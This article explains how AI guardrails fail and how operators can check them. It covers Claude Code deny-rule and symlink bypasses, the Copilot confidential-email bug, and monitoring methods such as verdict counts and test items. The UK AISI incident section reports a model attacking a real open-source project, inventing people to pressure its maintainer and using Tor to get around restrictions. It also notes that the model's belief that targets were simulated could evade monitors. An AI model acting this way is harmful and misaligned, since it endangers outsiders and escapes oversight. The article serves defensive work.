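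Narrow rules, such as one that allows a single testing command, stay in force. These rules save time, but they may also allow an unexpected option that makes the command destructive. Developers can instead send nearly all shell commands to the classifier, but then they have to wait for a verdict on each one.

A developer can also weaken the classifier while trying to strengthen it. Companies can add their own lists of actions to block to the classifier's instructions, but a new list replaces the built-in rules unless it includes a marker that stands for them. A company that adds one prohibition could therefore lose the standard rule against sending data outside the company.

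Instructions in the conversation are even less durable. If a user tells the agent not to publish any changes, the classifier treats this as a reason to block publishing. But it rereads the instruction from the conversation each time, and Claude Code shortens long conversations to make room. If shortening removes the instruction, the classifier no longer has that reason to block. Shortening is also the remedy when a conversation becomes too long for the classifier, so fixing that problem could remove the user's instruction. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that must not happen.

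### Deny rules that did not hold

In April 2026, IT Brief's *Claude Code flaw leaves deny rules vulnerable in long workflows* reported that Claude Code stopped enforcing deny rules when a command required more than a fixed number of security checks, and asked the user for approval instead. Researchers had found the limit in leaked source code.

Cyber Security News' *Critical Claude Code Flaw Silently Bypasses Developer-Configured Security Rules* attributes the limit to a performance optimisation. Anthropic has since released a fix, according to VPNCentral's *Critical Claude Code flaw could bypass deny rules with long command chains*.

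When a developer was present, the fault made Claude Code show a permission prompt instead of blocking a prohibited action, and users approve nearly all such prompts. The fault mattered more in automated systems that build and test software. As IT Brief points out, many of these systems approve actions automatically or run without a person present, so the prompt offered little protection.

The limit was reasonable, but Claude Code should not have treated a command more leniently because it was too long to check. Web firewalls can fail in a similar way when they let through the part of an upload that they never examined. Claude Code could have refused the command and told the agent to split it into shorter ones. That would have kept the checks fast while still checking each shorter command in full.

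Claude Code takes this stricter approach elsewhere. If it can't rule out that a command contains a dangerous deletion, it treats the command as if it contains one. If it can't determine which programs a command will run, it runs the developer's hook even though the hook's filter might not apply. Developers can test any such limit by checking that a forbidden action is still blocked both just below and just above it.

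Another fault involved symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. Even if a developer had forbidden Claude Code to open a file, it could still read that file through a link. This is a parsing discrepancy, because Claude Code checked the rule against the link's name, while the operating system opened the file the link pointed to.

OSV's *CVE-2025-59829* (2025), an official advisory, lists the fault as fixed in version 1.0.120. Four months later, GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) described nearly the same fault in all versions before 2.1.7 and rated its severity 7.5 out of 10. Either the first fix was incomplete or a later change undid it. The remedy is for the program to follow the link to the real file before applying the rule, which is a form of normalisation.

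With a sandbox, Claude Code has to do much less guessing about what a command will do, because the operating system limits which files the command can change and enforces that limit when the command tries to write. By default, however, Claude Code can retry a sandboxed command outside the sandbox, and an allow rule or bypass mode can approve the retry without asking anyone. Developers who want the sandbox to be a firm limit have to turn on its strict mode.

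## Filters that were not applied: Microsoft 365 Copilot and a British cyber test

Claude Code's deny rules failed on unusual input, such as very long commands and symbolic links. In early 2026 Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, did not apply a similar rule to ordinary emails in two standard mailbox folders.

### The confidential emails

Companies can label an email as confidential and set a data loss prevention (DLP) policy that bars Copilot from processing emails with that label. The policy acts as an inline filter between the mailbox and the model. If an employee asks Copilot to summarise the week's emails, it should leave out the labelled ones.

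The "work tab" of Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled confidential in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, according to *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* (Willing, 2026). TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that inboxes were unaffected, but replies often quote the message they answer, so Copilot presumably read some incoming emails too. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* attributes the bug to a code error at Microsoft. The customers' own labels and policies were in place, according to *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026).

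The fault, which Microsoft tracked as CW1226324, came to light on 21 January, though it is unclear who noticed it. Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026) says Microsoft confirmed the fault on 18 February and had deployed a fix worldwide. The "month" in that title runs from the fault's detection, so the fault may have lasted longer. Microsoft had not disclosed how many customers the fault affected, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft Copilot Bug Read Confidential Emails Without Permission*.

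Microsoft said that nobody saw information they weren't already authorised to see, which is plausible because people can normally open their own sent emails and drafts. But the policy was meant to keep certain text away from the AI, whoever was asking. A law firm that had promised a client not to put the client's papers through an AI system would have broken that promise even if only the client's own lawyer read the summary.

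An administrator had little chance of noticing. The policy was still in the settings, the labels were still on the emails, and Copilot returned normal summaries instead of errors. Users got the summaries they asked for, so they had no reason to complain. A fail-closed setting would probably not have helped, because nothing reported a failure.

The only visible sign of the failure was the absence of the standard message that, according to a Microsoft notice, tells users when a DLP policy has stopped Copilot from processing content. Few people would notice that it was missing. An administrator who tested the policy would probably have used an email in the inbox, where the policy still worked.

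### A filter switched off on purpose

In July 2026, by contrast, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, knew exactly which filters were off but was wrong about what would happen without them.

The institute was running seven models on simulated computer networks, where each had to solve a hacking challenge. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, it chose to give the models access to the open internet and to switch off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous hacking. AISI could do this because it is a trusted testing partner, and it wanted to measure what the models could do under the conditions of a real attacker. The models also needed the internet to download tools. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that internet access was standard in the institute's cyber tests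 at the time.

One remaining barrier was a sandbox of virtual machines, which kept the models away from the institute's other systems. No model escaped or tried to. But the sandbox didn't protect people elsewhere on the internet, and the institute was in effect relying on the models' own training to do that. It had not told the models to leave real people alone, because it wasn't clear that earlier models needed that instruction.

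Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 then submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. In all, the institute found 19 actions outside the task, 17 of them by Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 runs. It found no resulting harm.

An instruction not to attack would have helped, but not reliably. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack in a simulation and edited the model's summary of its earlier work. With 16 edits indicating that the target was a real person outside the test, Mythos 5 attacked in every run. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Such an instruction would normally be in the prompt, where it might have more effect.

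The actions began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and staff stopped every run within an hour. Mythos 5 had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosts the project. If the model had not used Tor, the alert might have come later, because the test itself had no monitor. UK AISI acknowledges that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough.

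The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed its test design, and it resumed most of the paused tests, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Testers will still need to switch off the developers' classifiers to measure a model's full ability, so the new barriers have to work without the classifiers. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says the test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

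The new monitoring has a weak point if it relies on the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor evidence, that its targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a separate incident that Anthropic had analysed, where similar reasoning by Mythos 5 would probably have kept Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor from flagging the model's actions.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests, all built by one outside partner, in which Claude models broke into real systems. The cyber safeguards were off on purpose, as usual. The models were supposed to be offline, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

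Anthropic found three of these incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan left out a set of tests that also turned out to have internet access, so Anthropic did not find the fourth incident, from January 2026, until August. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The institute noticed a problem after three days in a test it knew was online, while Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident in a test everyone believed was offline.

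### Counting verdicts

A filter that an application never calls produces no error message, so operators need evidence that it is working. The simplest evidence is a count of its verdicts. If an application sent 10,000 requests to a model yesterday, the filter should have returned 10,000 verdicts.

The number of requests and the number the filter checked have to come from different sources. If the filter supplies both, a request that never reached it is missing from both, and the numbers still match. The model's own usage record or the bill is a better source for the number of requests.

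Totals can also hide a gap. If 2,000 of a company's million daily requests come from a new application that someone forgot to connect to the filter, overall coverage is still 99.8%, so the company should measure each application separately. For Copilot, the useful breakdown would have been by folder.

Retries can hide a missing verdict. A gateway that sends a check twice may record two verdicts for one request, so the total can look right even though another request got none. Numbering each request and matching it to its verdict avoids this.

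The count should include only real verdicts. It should exclude responses with Azure's error object, because those requests received no verdict. It should also exclude the zero scores from Cloudflare's old proxy and the "no problems found" that Fiddler returns by default after a crash, if the operator can recognise them.

### Items that the filter must block

A firewall in detection-only mode returns a verdict on every request but lets all of them through, so a complete count of verdicts doesn't show that a "block" verdict stops anything. To test that, someone has to send an item that should be blocked and check whether it arrives.

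Antivirus users can check that a scanner is working with the EICAR test file, a harmless string of 68 characters that antivirus makers have agreed to treat as a virus. If a user saves the file and the scanner doesn't react, the scanner is off or isn't scanning that folder. A reaction proves less, because a scanner can detect EICAR even if its virus list is a year out of date.

An operator of an AI filter can make two test items of this kind. One is a nonsense phrase on the filter's blocklist, which, if blocked, confirms that text reaches the filter and that blocks take effect. The other is an invented example of what the filter is meant to catch, such as a fake customer record, which also tests whether the classifier is working. For an agent, the test action must be harmless if it succeeds, such as deleting an empty folder created only for the test.

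The test items must travel by the same routes as real traffic. For Copilot, an administrator could keep one labelled email in each of the inbox, Sent Items and Drafts, and use a test account every morning to request a summary of each email. Each test should pass only if the refusal message appears. On the first morning of the fault, two of the three tests would have failed.

Test items are good at finding a filter that is off and poor at finding one that is off occasionally. If a filter skips a share *p* of requests at random, the chance that *n* test items reveal it at least once is

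1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

One test is enough to detect a filter that skips every request. If the filter skips 1% of requests, it takes 299 tests to have a 95% chance of detecting the gap, and if it skips 0.1%, it takes nearly 3,000. The verdict count reveals such gaps sooner because it covers all the traffic.

### When nothing is blocked

An operator can also set an alarm to sound when blocks stop occurring. How long it should wait depends on the normal rate of blocks. If blocks occur independently and the operator expects *k* of them in some period, the chance that a working filter blocks nothing in that period is e⁻ᵏ.

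A filter that blocks 0.05% of 100,000 daily requests blocks about 50 a day. Four hours without a block would happen by chance about once in 4,000 such periods, so an alarm is justified, though operators have to allow for quieter traffic at night. At 1,000 requests a day, the same filter blocks one every two days, and an alarm would have to wait for six days without a block to keep the chance of a false alarm down to 5%.

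Scheduled test items solve this. If operators send one every hour, a working filter blocks at least one item an hour however little traffic there is, so an hour without a block means something is wrong.

The alarm could also miss other failures. Copilot still respected the labels in inboxes, so a company's total would have fallen but not to zero. If a filter never worked, there is no earlier rate to compare with. The alarm also has to treat missing data as a fault. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, one setting switched off both the blocking and the logging, so an alarm triggered only by a log entry reading "zero" would not have gone off for eleven months.

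### Recording what changed

When an alarm sounds, a record of configuration changes shortens the search for the cause, which is often something somebody changed that day. Each entry should state which setting changed, who changed it, when and why.

Operators also need to compare the settings they wrote with the ones in force. *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?*, an October 2026 guide from the consultancy Convective, cites a GitHub tool that checks the settings companies use to control GitHub's coding assistant. GitHub released the tool because badly formed files and unsupported settings "can prevent policies from being enforced". The tool can catch a broken file, but the settings in a valid file may still have no effect.

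Customers would not have found the cause of the Copilot fault in their records, because none of them had changed anything. A supplier can change a filter's behaviour without notice, so it makes sense for customers to run the test items on a schedule as well as after their own changes.

The British test suggests adding an entry for settings that are off on purpose, stating what the operator is relying on instead and when to reconsider. The institute's settings were not secret, but the assumption that models would not use the internet against real people had gone out of date. A review date tied to each new model would have forced someone to re-examine that assumption.

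### Proof that a guardrail ran

All of these checks are for the operator. Somebody using another company's agent can't see its logs and has to take the company's word that a guardrail is running. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for the developer to prove that the guardrail is running without revealing how the agent works.

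The method relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer that runs a program and can sign a statement about which program it is. It also uses hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and in practice any change to the data changes the code. The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer puts an open-source guardrail and its settings inside a public wrapper program and loads it into the sealed area. The hardware calculates a hash of the program, *m*.
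2. The developer adds the private agent. The wrapper controls what goes into and out of it, including tool calls where there are any.
3. When a user sends a message *x* and the agent produces a response *r*, the wrapper calculates *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*). The sealed area signs a document containing *m* and *d*.
4. The user checks the signature, compares *m* with a hash of the public code, and compares *d* with a hash of the message and response they have.

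If all three match, the public program handled that message and produced that response. Jin and colleagues tried changing a line of the guardrail's code, a byte of the signed document and the text of the response. The checks detected all 210 attempts.

They built the system on Amazon's cloud for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. In a test with Llama Guard 3, the average combined time for the response and the guardrail rose from about 2.5 to 3.4 seconds, and signing added another tenth of a second. The machine cost 19 cents an hour instead of one cent, because the sealed area has to hold the whole program in memory. A financial adviser could afford that for a chatbot, though perhaps a hobbyist could not.

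Jin and colleagues warn against presenting this as proof of safety. Llama Guard missed 46% of the unsafe items in their test, and each of those could have come with a valid proof. A dishonest developer can study the open-source guardrail and write an agent whose misleading answers get past it. If the agent can run commands inside the sealed area, it might bypass the guardrail altogether, so the researchers suggest limiting the private part to written instructions.

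The proof also covers only what runs inside the sealed area. In the test, Llama Guard ran on an outside service, so the signed document could show that the wrapper was built to call that service, but not what the service did with the text. The user has to trust both the service and Amazon, because Amazon's system measures the program and holds the signing keys.

A valid proof also doesn't rule out failing open. If the public wrapper is written to release an answer when the guardrail times out, it has still run as published, and the signature on the unchecked answer is valid. Users could discover this by reading the wrapper's code, which Copilot's customers could not do, but Jin and colleagues expect most users to rely on others' judgement. They recommend requesting proofs only for guardrails and wrappers that researchers have already tested. Those tests would need to cover cases where the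 guardrail doesn't respond.
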